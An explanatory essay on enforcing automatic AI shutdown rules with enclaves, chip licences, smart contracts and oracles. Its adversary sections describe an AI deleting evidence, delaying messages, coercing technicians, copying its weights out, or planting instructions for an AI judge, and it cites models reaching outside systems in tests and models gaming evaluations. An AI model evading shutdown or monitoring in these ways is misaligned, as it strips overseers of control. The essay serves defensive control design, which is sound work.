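# Enforcing a collapse rule for AI with smart contracts or trusted execution environments

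## What a collapse rule is and who might try to defeat it

A collapse rule is a rule set in advance that shuts an AI system down or takes something from it when a stated condition holds, without anyone making a further decision. The term is not standard. Journalists and legislators usually say "kill switch", which in newspaper reports such as *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* (2026) covers any software or hardware guardrail that could disrupt unwanted action by an AI agent.

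Most kill switches work only if a person decides to use them. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Somebody would still have to decide to use it. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told Hall that people might have to choose before they had all the information. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND added that a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs, so a company has reasons to hold off even if the switch is trivial to build. With a collapse rule, people make the decision in advance, when they write the rule, which then takes effect automatically along with any mistakes they made in it.

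Such a rule is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. If that mechanism is ordinary software, the AI system or the company that runs it may be able to edit the software. The two main candidates for something harder to edit are hardware that shields a program from the rest of the machine and a blockchain, which many independent computers run together.

### The four parts of a rule

Frazier (2026) observed in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have left unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A collapse rule can be divided into a trigger, a decision, a means of enforcement and a thing taken away.

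The trigger is the condition that sets off the rule, together with the evidence that the condition has been met. The decision turns that evidence into an order. In a collapse rule, a computer must calculate the decision, for example by comparing a count with a limit. The means of enforcement carries out the order, and might be a circuit breaker, a check inside the software that runs the model, or a circuit on the chip. The rule can take away computing power, network access, passwords or money.

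These parts can fail separately. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring flagged a research run and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The trigger had worked but enforcement had failed, and OpenAI said this failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

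The choice of what to take away is also easy to get wrong. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, a small program that calls the model and passes its output to tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, noted in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut agents' links to the infrastructure running their models, as well as stop the agents' processes. *AI's kill switch*, a Gulf News opinion article that reported this advice, gave the example that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system.

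### How AI companies stop their systems today

No single button shuts down a strong AI system. A company can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many machines, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026). Shutting down AI within one building is easy; Vermeer told Hall that "you literally unplug a cable". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most AI laboratories have different ways of shutting AI down, as The Indian Express reported in *AI kill switch* (2026).

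*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure. Automated monitors watch the model's internal activity and actions, and send an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to pause, but people still have to carry it out. OpenAI wants to move to "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" (quoted by Axios).

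Anthropic has focused more on testing whether monitors notice sabotage. In a test that Axios described, its monitoring never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, and caught only eight every time. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. A customer can apply it to a single request or, in an emergency, to a whole company account.

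OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) announced a central system of the same name for stopping research jobs, and Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) explained how it works. Each job receives an identification number, which it passes to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, whenever it needs output. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request, and the engine refuses the job's later requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engine caches authorisations to cope with the traffic. If Control Room itself goes down, all requests fail. Engineers call this design fail-closed, meaning that the system stops when permission, power or communication is missing. Control Room covers research jobs, and OpenAI has separate means of taking down the models that serve its customers.

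One OpenAI measure already amounts to a collapse rule. Training runs without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The measure has all four parts of a collapse rule, but OpenAI controls all of them, so outsiders have to ask OpenAI whether the rule is still in place.

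### Why editable software is a weak place for the rule

Suppose the rule is a small program on the same server as the AI system, with its limit in a settings file. Anyone with permission to write to that file can raise the limit. Anyone with administrator rights can stop the program, feed it false readings or block the message it sends. Companies now give AI agents permission to write code and manage servers, so the system under the rule may already hold some of these rights or obtain them through a security flaw. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI fordert verpflichtende nationale Sicherheitsregeln für KI* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached external systems during tests, and that OpenAI said the incidents showed how hard unexpected behaviour is to contain.

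Control Room is a partial remedy. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because the code of research jobs changes often and is written by many people. Every request must pass through one of the engine's few, uniform paths, so a job cannot escape by ignoring an instruction to stop. But the engine is still software, and someone with enough rights over the machines can replace it.

In a 2025 speech reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said that safety work in software "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He wanted to make sure people can by building kill switches into the hardware itself.

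### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A company, the operator, serves a language model to customers on 1,000 accelerators, the chips that run the model. The chips are in a hall that the operator rents in someone else's data centre, and the operator's technicians can open the racks. The model may run only while it has a valid licence, which an outside body, the authoriser, signs with a key it holds. The operator has also locked a $10 million deposit in a smart contract. Under the collapse rule, if any of the model's servers opens a connection to an address outside an agreed list, all 1,000 accelerators stop and the operator loses the deposit.

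The record of the forbidden connection is the trigger, and comparing the address with the list is the decision. How to enforce that decision is still an open question. Stopping the accelerators ends the model's activity on them. Forfeiting the deposit costs the operator 10,000 dollars per accelerator, but the model loses nothing, so the deposit can only help by giving the operator a reason to run the system carefully. If an accelerator rents for 2 dollars an hour, the whole cluster costs 48,000 dollars a day and the deposit equals about 208 days of rent. An operator who expects to earn more than that by ignoring the rule has a reason to look for a way around it.

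### The technical building blocks

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the operator and the authoriser record the hash of the rule's code when they agree on it, either can later check whether a copy is the same code.

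A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both that key and the exact message, so a licence with one altered digit fails the check. A valid signature does not prove that the owner signed the message, because anyone with a copy of the private key can produce the same signature.

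The trusted computing base of a system is all the hardware, firmware and software in which a fault could break the system's security. "Trusted" means that the system depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. For a rule that runs as an ordinary program, the base includes practically the whole host machine, with its operating system, firmware and hypervisor (the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones). That is many millions of lines of code, plus everyone with an administrator's password, which is harder to inspect than a smaller base would be.

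An enclave, or trusted execution environment, can make the base smaller. It is a part of a processor that runs a program so that the host's other software can neither read nor alter it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, explains that this protects the program even from the operating system and the hypervisor, which can ordinarily see and change everything in the programs above them. The hardware can also sign a report of which program is running inside, called an attestation. Most mobile phones contain an enclave, for instance to guard the owner's face data, and so do many server processors and Nvidia's recent accelerators.

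A blockchain is a public log that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. Users can add entries but not delete them, and the nodes follow a protocol to agree on the order. Allen and colleagues compare it to a bulletin board where every reader sees the same final record and no single party can keep a valid entry out. Its drawbacks are that the contents are public by default and that every validating node repeats every computation, so heavy computation has to be done elsewhere.

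A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, and every node runs it identically. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code, so it is a natural place for the 10 million dollars. But it can read only what is already on the blockchain, so somebody has to report a forbidden connection to it. It also can't switch off an accelerator. It can record that the accelerators must stop, but some device in the hall has to read that record and act on it.

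Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed to close this last gap with "provable contracts", probably the closest published idea to a collapse rule enforced by hardware. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they extended smart contracts to physical devices such as drones and AI chips. Secure hardware would check that an action complies with a formal specification before the device performs it. Their contracts would block a forbidden action, whereas a collapse rule responds after one has happened. They also asked for mathematical proof that the hardware itself complies, and acknowledged that some components of the scheme did not yet exist.

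### Three adversaries

Whether a design is secure depends on who attacks it. For a collapse rule, three adversaries need separate treatment.

The first is an AI system with software access only. In the worst case, it controls all the software on the host, including administrator accounts. In the example, the model could then delete the record of the forbidden connection, set back the server's clock or delay messages from the authoriser. It has no physical access to the hardware, but it might persuade, bribe or blackmail someone who does, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to be able to do. A model with an accomplice among the technicians no longer belongs in this class.

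The second is an operator with physical access to the machines. The operator stands to lose both the revenue and the deposit. Its technicians can open a server, attach measuring equipment to the memory, swap components or unplug the network cable, and can do so for months without anyone outside the hall noticing.

The third possible attacker is a state or a chip maker that can alter the hardware before the operator receives it. Allen and colleagues warn that buyers cannot rule out a back door in the processor, and that the design of attestation does not prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid reports for a false enclave. Forging reports would not necessarily let them read an enclave already in operation. But in the example, they could defeat the rule if the authoriser received 1,000 valid reports that it was running when some of the accelerators were not running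 it.

A design that stops the first of these adversaries may not stop the second. In one such design, the operator's servers store the model only in encrypted form, and the decryption key exists only inside an enclave, along with the program that enforces the rule. When the trigger arrives, the program erases the key and halts the model. An AI system with full control of the operating system cannot read the key or change the program. If it shuts down the enclave, the key is lost and the model cannot restart, so the design is fail-closed. This assumes that the enclave works as intended, and Allen and colleagues note that flaws in real processors have sometimes let software into enclaves.

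The operator can defeat the rule even without such a mistake. Allen and colleagues point out that the enclaves now common in servers gave up protection against physical attack in order to cover terabytes of memory at low cost. These enclaves encrypt memory in a way that always turns the same data into the same ciphertext, and researchers have exploited this with a device placed on the connection between processor and memory. An operator who recovers the decryption key this way can run the model on other machines without the rule, while the enclave in the rented hall keeps running the correct program.

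The deposit has a different weakness. Tampering with hardware in the hall can't change the smart contract's code or the balance it holds. But the contract pays out based on evidence, and in the example the evidence of a forbidden connection comes from the operator's own servers.

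## Withholding permission instead of sending a stop command

In the invented example, 1,000 accelerators must stop once a server opens a forbidden connection. The simplest design sends them a stop command over the operator's network and through the host's software, which the AI system may control. Whoever controls that path can defeat the rule by blocking the command.

Moving the rule into an enclave does not fix this. The host's operating system controls when the enclave's program gets processor time, so the host can stop running it. If the enclave was supposed to send the stop order, it never does, and the accelerators keep running.

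The alternative is to let the accelerators run only while they keep receiving permission. An adversary who blocks messages, halts the enclave or unplugs the cable then causes the shutdown they wanted to avoid, so the design is fail-closed. Engineers also call it a dead man's switch, after the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) chose this design for an off-switch inside AI chips because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown location.

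A stop order is still useful because it can work faster than waiting for permission to run out. An accelerator can stop when it receives an order or when its permission runs out, whichever comes first. An adversary who blocks the order can then keep the accelerator running only until the current permission runs out.

### How a chip licence works

In Petrie's design, the chip generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for this number. The chip checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance, a counter that starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. The chip stops when the allowance reaches zero again. Every licence needs a new nonce, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Thousands of small circuits on each chip, called security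 blocks, would each do this check separately.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide any such scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttling action, which the chip takes when the licence runs out. The meter could count hours, energy, data transfers or the chip's clock cycles, and the choice affects what a refusal achieves. A one-hour licence needs a clock that the host can't set back. If the licence instead covers a number of operations, a counter is enough, but an idle chip doesn't use up its allowance, so an operator could leave it switched on and use the rest weeks after the authoriser has refused a new licence. Allowances in Petrie's design also add up, so a refusal may have no effect for a long time if the authoriser doesn't limit how many licences each chip can load at once.

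Under a scheme called Intel On Demand, customers already buy licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the scheme as a precedent for a worldwide "pause button", in which a regulator or treaty body would pause AI development by refusing to renew chip licences. The pause button would work even for chips without an internet connection, since someone can carry a licence to them on a storage device.

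An adversary who gains nothing from silence will try to obtain permission dishonestly. Signatures stop counterfeit licences, nonces stop reuse, and a device number in the licence stops an operator from using one chip's licence on another. Protecting the authoriser from deception is harder. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approval could be automatic under normal conditions. If "normal" only means that the authoriser has received no bad news, the host can keep getting licences by suppressing bad news. The authoriser should therefore renew a licence only after receiving a new report that the forbidden event has not happened.

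### The crypto drip and the built-in expiry date

Tegmark and Omohundro listed two versions of this idea among the research problems at the end of their 2023 paper. One is the "crypto drip", a steady supply of cryptographic tokens that an accelerator needs to keep operating. They credited it to Anthony Aguirre, who wrote about it in 2022. A regulator could issue tokens to a project it had approved, and the project would distribute them among its machines. Issuing fewer tokens would slow the project down, and issuing none would stop it. The tokens would have to expire after a short time, or else the project could stockpile them and keep running after the regulator stopped issuing them.

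Tegmark and Omohundro compared the drip of tokens to breeding dangerous bacteria that need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape the laboratory. The comparison holds only if every machine a model might escape to also needs tokens, and today's accelerators do not.

Their other proposal, "mortal AI", gives a program a built-in expiry date after which compliant hardware will not run it. The hardware would need its own trustworthy clock. This rule is about the simplest collapse rule possible, because nobody has to collect evidence or refuse anything. But nobody can bring the date forward if the model turns out to be dangerous in its first week, so an expiry date works better as a backstop, in case the authoriser neglects its job, than as the main rule.

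### How long the system runs after a refusal

Suppose each licence is valid for a time L after issue, and the accelerator requests a new one at intervals of r, where r is shorter than L. If the authoriser decides to refuse further licences just after issuing one, the system can run for the full L. If it decides just before the next request, the current licence has L − r left. The system therefore stops between L − r and L after the decision.

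The same calculation applies to a lost connection. In the worst case, the connection fails just before a renewal, when L − r remains on the licence. The system can keep running through any outage shorter than L − r if it requests a new licence as soon as the connection returns.

If a licence is valid for 60 minutes and renewed every 10, the system can run for up to 60 minutes after a refusal and can lose its connection for at least 50 minutes before it has to stop. If the licence is valid for 10 minutes and renewed every 2, those times fall to 10 and 8 minutes.

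A system can't both stop quickly after a refusal and keep running through long outages, because the accelerator receives no new licence in either case. If it must stop within 10 minutes of a refusal, it must also stop during an 11-minute outage. Renewing licences more often brings the outage tolerance closer to L but increases traffic. For the 1,000 accelerators in the example, renewing every 10 minutes requires 144,000 licences a day, and every 2 minutes requires 720,000.

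Petrie would accept a slow stop and make licences valid for days. If the connection failed, people would have time to send licences by satellite or carry them to the site. That suits Petrie's main purpose of denying thieves and smugglers the use of large numbers of chips.

Waiting for a licence to expire is much too slow against a model that is trying to copy itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model's file is 1,000 gigabytes and the hall has a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Sending one copy takes a little over 13 minutes. If the copying starts at the moment of refusal, a 60-minute licence leaves time for four complete copies, and a 10-minute licence leaves time for three quarters of one.

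### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that others remain if one fails. One layer is Control Room, which can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The delay comes from cached authorisations, which are in effect licences with an L of at most 35 seconds, about a seventeenth of the 10-minute licence.

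Raj reported that OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. By the calculation above, even a momentary failure of Control Room would then interrupt every job. A company may accept this inside its own research network, but the choice would be harder if the permission came from an outside authoriser over the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that OpenAI first applied the fail-closed setting to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to other research within days.

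CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin when the order reaches Control Room, so they exclude the time spent detecting the problem and deciding to intervene. The job's own code may also keep running after the 35 seconds, though it gets no more output from the model.

The September 2026 incident shows how much time the earlier steps can take. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised its alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, so almost all of the two-and-a-half-hour delay came after people knew. Compared with that delay, the difference between a 35-second shutdown and a 10-minute licence expiry hardly matters. If the run had needed a 10-minute licence that the authoriser would not renew while an alert was open,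 it would have stopped within about 25 minutes of the start of the incident, even with nobody at work.

Control Room also can't withhold anything from a model that runs outside it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously searches its infrastructure for such models.

### What a rule can withhold

A collapse rule can withhold things other than permission to compute. The table compares five of them by how fast the loss takes effect, what could replace them, and what happens to a copy of the model on someone else's machines.

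| Withheld | Takes effect | Possible substitutes | Copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | In seconds, or after hours if there is a backup supply | Batteries, generators, another data centre | Keeps running |
| Chip licence | Within L | Chips that need no licence | Keeps running on such chips |
| Key to the model's weights | At once if an enclave erases the key and the decrypted weights; otherwise at the next restart | A stolen key or an unencrypted copy | Cannot start without the key |
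| Access credentials | In seconds to hours, depending on how often each service checks them | Other accounts, stolen passwords | Loses access wherever it uses the same credentials |
| Money | After days or longer | Other funds | Keeps running |

Cutting the power doesn't rely on any mechanism in the chip. It can also be fail-closed if the supply runs through a switch that a magnet holds shut and a spring opens when the control signal disappears. But data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut, so the switch has to sit between these and the accelerators. The operator in the example has technicians in the hall who could run a cable around the switch.

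With licences, the authoriser can be more selective, refusing one operator or one chip and leaving the others running. The weakness is that operators could instead use chips that need no licence. O'Gara and colleagues noted in 2025 that makers were producing these chips in growing quantities, so each year of delay adds to the stock.

Credentials matter most for an AI agent that works through other companies' services. Without its passwords, it can't send emails or make payments, even if the model keeps running. The bank or email provider checks the credentials, so it will also refuse a copy of the agent in another country if that copy uses the same ones. It won't block a copy that has opened its own account.

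Withholding money is the slowest method, because an operator who can't pay for rented accelerators keeps them until the provider acts on the unpaid bill. Forfeiting a deposit, or stake, doesn't stop any machine.

### Encrypted weights and copies elsewhere

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them, along with enough accelerators and fairly ordinary software, can run the model. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, somebody leaked the weights within a week, and they spread over the file-sharing network BitTorrent. After that, switching off Meta's own computers would not have stopped other people from running the model.

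Encryption is the main defence against the use of copied weights. In a scheme that Al Ramiah and colleagues call model locking, AI chips encrypt the weights during training, and only authorised chips can decrypt them. A third party holds the key and releases it after assessing the model's risks. Someone who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. The scheme needs new hardware, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that it will take one to five years of further research.

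They also acknowledge that model locking does not stop the original developer from misusing the model internally. The developer has to run the model to train and test it, and the lock only prevents the model from leaving. This is a serious gap for a collapse rule, because the developer and the operator are often the same company. To bind the developer, the rule has to include a way to withdraw the key later.

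A key is hard to withdraw, because anyone who has seen it can keep a copy. The authoriser would therefore have to send it straight into an enclave, encrypted so that the host cannot read it. When the licence lapses, the enclave must erase both the key and the decrypted weights in the accelerators' memory. If it erases only the key, the model keeps running until someone restarts it. The operator must also never have had an unencrypted copy of the weights, because one forgotten backup made before encryption would defeat the scheme.

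Licences and encrypted weights work best together. An expired licence stops the machines that the authoriser knows about, and encryption makes copies on other machines useless. In the example, the enclave could hold the key only while it has a valid 10-minute licence. The model would then stop within 10 minutes of the authoriser refusing to renew the licence, and anyone who copied the encrypted file in that time couldn't run it.

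### When a sudden stop does harm

A fail-closed rule can stop a model when stopping is dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses the model in the example to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, or a power company uses it to balance the grid. If a digger cuts the data centre's cable, the model stops after 10 minutes even though nobody has broken a rule. Someone who wants to harm the hospital can also cut the cable on purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro saw the same problem with hardware that disables itself when it detects tampering, because an attacker can trigger the protection deliberately. The authoriser is also a weak point. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed all its signing keys, the chips would stop permanently.

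O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts can cause trouble when there are thousands of chips. If each of the 1,000 accelerators stopped by mistake just once a year, the operator would have almost three false stops a day. Each could interrupt a job that runs on many accelerators at once.

The usual reply is to restrict the system in stages. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a chip whose licence has expired could keep working at reduced capacity, or lose one capability, such as fast memory transfers, and keep the others. In the example, the model might lose its internet access after 10 minutes without a new licence, drop to a tenth of its computing power after 30 minutes, and stop after two hours. The hospital would have most of that time to switch to its backup procedure.

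The AI system gets the same two hours. A tenth of 1,000 accelerators is still 100, and if each copy of the model needs eight, 12 copies can keep running. Slowing the chips is therefore a good way to delay the training of a new model, which takes enormous amounts of computation, but a poor way to contain an agent that needs only a few minutes to do damage. For an agent, the rule should remove network access and credentials first and make the slower reductions later. The hospital's staff could still ask the model questions over a local connection.

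If the system stops at once on an explicit refusal but follows the slow schedule when the connection is lost, an adversary who expects a refusal can block the message and make it look like a lost connection. The slow schedule then sets the real limit, so L is two hours under this rule, regardless of the licence's length. A hospital needs a backup in any case, because data centres also fail for ordinary reasons. If the backup works, the authoriser can keep the licence short. Without a backup, the options are a longer licence, which gives a dangerous system more time to act, or not giving the work to a system under a collapse rule.

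## How the rule learns that its condition has been met

An authoriser can refuse a licence because of a forbidden connection only if it has evidence of the connection. In the invented example, that evidence is a record from the operator's own servers. If somebody deletes the record, the accelerators will keep getting licences, even if nobody can break into the enclave. A false record will stop 1,000 accelerators for no reason.

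### Triggers that a machine can check

Some conditions are much easier for a machine to check than others. The table starts with the easiest.

| Trigger | What a machine can check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signature | The licence, using the authoriser's public key | Someone steals the private key or deceives the authoriser |
| Number of operations | A counter in the chip | The operator moves work to chips that nobody counts |
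| Expiry of time | A clock | The host sets the clock back |
| Power drawn | A meter on the supply | The operator adds a second supply |
| Network traffic | Addresses and volumes, using a device on the cable | A server at a permitted address forwards the messages |
| Deceived its users | Only substitutes, such as a test score | The model passes the test and deceives people anyway |
| Pursued a forbidden goal | Only substitutes | As above |

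A chip can check the first three by itself. Measuring power and traffic requires a device that somebody has to install and protect, and the readings are only indirect evidence of what the model is doing. A power meter can show that the accelerators are busy, but training a new model and serving customers may use similar amounts of power. A device on the network cable suits the trigger in the example because it can read the address on each message, even if the contents are encrypted.

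To check for deception, a machine would have to compare what the model told people with the facts, and probably also with what the model had reason to believe, which no meter does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit in its proposal to seal a second processor in with each AI chip to check the chip's work. Petrie and colleagues expected this processor to verify how much computation a training run used, roughly where the chip was, and whether it had a valid licence. But they acknowledged that it often could not detect misuse, because misuse depends on what people do with a result after it leaves the chip. If someone uses a model to look for security flaws in a computer system, the chip cannot detect whether they want to repair the flaws or exploit them.

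In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggested rules that would make misuse harder without the chip having to recognise it. A chip could refuse to work far from a trusted landmark, run only approved models, or block large unauthorised training runs. They also considered having a third party tell the chip about the user's circumstances, but warned that this would in effect let the third party decide who may use the chips. Such a rule would no longer be a collapse rule, because someone would have to make a decision each time.

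Aarne and Petrie hoped researchers would develop a general test for deception that the chip could require a model to pass. The test would have to run automatically and resist cheating. A developer can train a model to behave differently when tested, and Petrie and colleagues called making tests robust to this a very difficult open problem. Another suggestion was to require developers to use a minimum amount of computation to supervise each model. A machine can count this computation, but a developer could meet the requirement with a lot of useless supervision.

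### Conditions in ordinary words

Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, has made many automatic payments that depended on the meaning of ordinary words. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, described a market with over $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. People disagreed about whether that was a suit, and the final ruling was that it was not. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required "permanent" peace.

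Even a plain fact can cause a dispute if the evidence is late. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* describes a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but did not disclose the sale until June 1. Polymarket said that a confirmation after the deadline did not count, although the question was about when the sale took place. A collapse rule can have the same problem if a record of a forbidden connection arrives after the authoriser has renewed the licence. The rule should therefore specify which evidence counts and when it must arrive. Late evidence should still block the next licence, so that the operator does not gain by delaying it.

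Better wording may not prevent most disputes. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 others, and asked which ones would lead to a dispute. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports. This is weak evidence, because the models might have missed ambiguities that a good lawyer would have noticed.

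### How an oracle works

A smart contract can't look up a fact on a website. All the nodes have to run the contract and get the same result, but a website might give them different answers at different times, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. An oracle solves this by putting one answer on the blockchain for all the nodes to read.

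The most common design is a committee of servers. According to Allen and colleagues, the servers fetch the data independently, and a program discards outliers and combines the rest into one answer. The committee typically works as long as fewer than a third of its members are dishonest, so a committee of seven can tolerate two. If five members report zero forbidden connections and two report 50, the median is still zero.

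This guarantee does not ensure that the members are independent and honest. Polymarket settles many of its bets through UMA, where someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands unless someone challenges it in time, and Kota says about 1.5 percent of proposals are challenged. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they hold. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports a Wall Street Journal finding that in most disputed markets, the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. Voting also takes 48 to 96 hours, which may be acceptable for seizing a deposit but is far too slow to stop a model that is copying itself.

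Town Crier, an oracle that Allen and colleagues describe, uses an enclave instead of a committee. Websites normally send data over an encrypted connection using the protocol TLS, which protects the data with a key that the website and the visitor share. Since the visitor also has the key, they could forge a page and claim that it came from the website. Town Crier prevents this by keeping the key inside the enclave:

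1. The enclave receives a request that names a website and a question, along with any password it needs, in encrypted form.
2. It connects to the website and fetches the data.
3. It works out the answer to the question.
4. It outputs the answer with an attestation that the agreed program produced it.

In the example, the website could belong to the data centre's internet provider, and the question could be whether the operator's servers contacted any address outside the list. The authoriser would learn only the answer, without seeing the operator's other traffic. If no answer arrives, the authoriser should refuse the licence.

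The third design uses an AI model to judge evidence that needs interpretation. In one study that Allen and colleagues review, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.3 percent of 1,660 Polymarket questions correctly, and 99.7 percent of those about sports. UMA's own AI system got 75 percent right, compared with 98.2 percent for the people who propose answers to UMA, partly because the system sometimes answered before the deadline. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

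Manipulation is a more lasting problem. Allen and colleagues give the example of a bank statement with hidden text that misleads a model but is invisible to a loan officer. They suggest accepting documents only directly from trusted websites, so that applicants can't tamper with them. That defence doesn't help a judge that reads a suspect model's conversations, because the suspect model wrote much of the text and could have included instructions to the judge.

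### Genuine data can be false

An oracle can prove where data came from, but not that the data is true. In April 2026, somebody seems to have exploited this at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, where Polymarket used a weather station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the reading on April 15 jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees Celsius in 12 minutes, and one trader made more than $21,000. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police.

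Even a perfect oracle would have relayed this reading, because it came unaltered from the right station. A larger committee would not have helped, since all its members would have read the same thermometer. People noticed the reading because they could compare it with others. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that members of a French climate association had flagged an earlier jump to 22 degrees on April 6, after an afternoon that averaged 18. Polymarket then switched to the station at another airport, so the bets still depended on a single station.

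The operator in the example could do something similar without touching the measuring device. If the authoriser installs a sealed traffic meter that signs its reports, the operator can lay a second cable and use it for the forbidden connections. The meter will keep sending accurate, correctly signed reports, but only about the first cable.

### The rulebook theorem

Another approach is to inspect the programs that an AI system writes before they run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, showed that this approach has a limit. In his setting, an AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, which can read the code and test it with no time limit. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden operation. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and every program it approves must have a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check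 in finite time. Pérez-Acle proved that no such rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

The proof uses a program that simulates another program and performs the forbidden operation if the simulation ever ends. This program is safe exactly when the simulated one runs forever. A complete rulebook would therefore make it possible to confirm that a program runs forever whenever it does. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, implies that this is impossible.

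For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, one can write a safe program that it fails to approve. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The rulebook can't approve the program, because approval would make it unsafe. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe because it never performs the forbidden operation.

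Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because the gatekeeper can run a program and wait for the forbidden operation, which an unsafe program will eventually perform. Pérez-Acle showed that even this one-sided check does not exist for the requirement that a program's output must not depend on a secret, or for the requirement that a program must eventually answer every request.

The theorem depends on three assumptions:

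- The assistant can write programs that perform any possible computation, with no limit on how long they run.
- The rule concerns what a program visibly does, and not what its code looks like.
- A machine must be able to check the evidence for every approval.

A time limit removes the first assumption. The gatekeeper can then always answer correctly by running each program up to the limit, but no method that is always correct can be much faster on every program. If the limit is an hour, some short programs will take about an hour to check.

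A gatekeeper can also avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting some safe programs, because the theorem only rules out approving every safe program and no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle points to the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. This is good enough if it can approve the programs people need.

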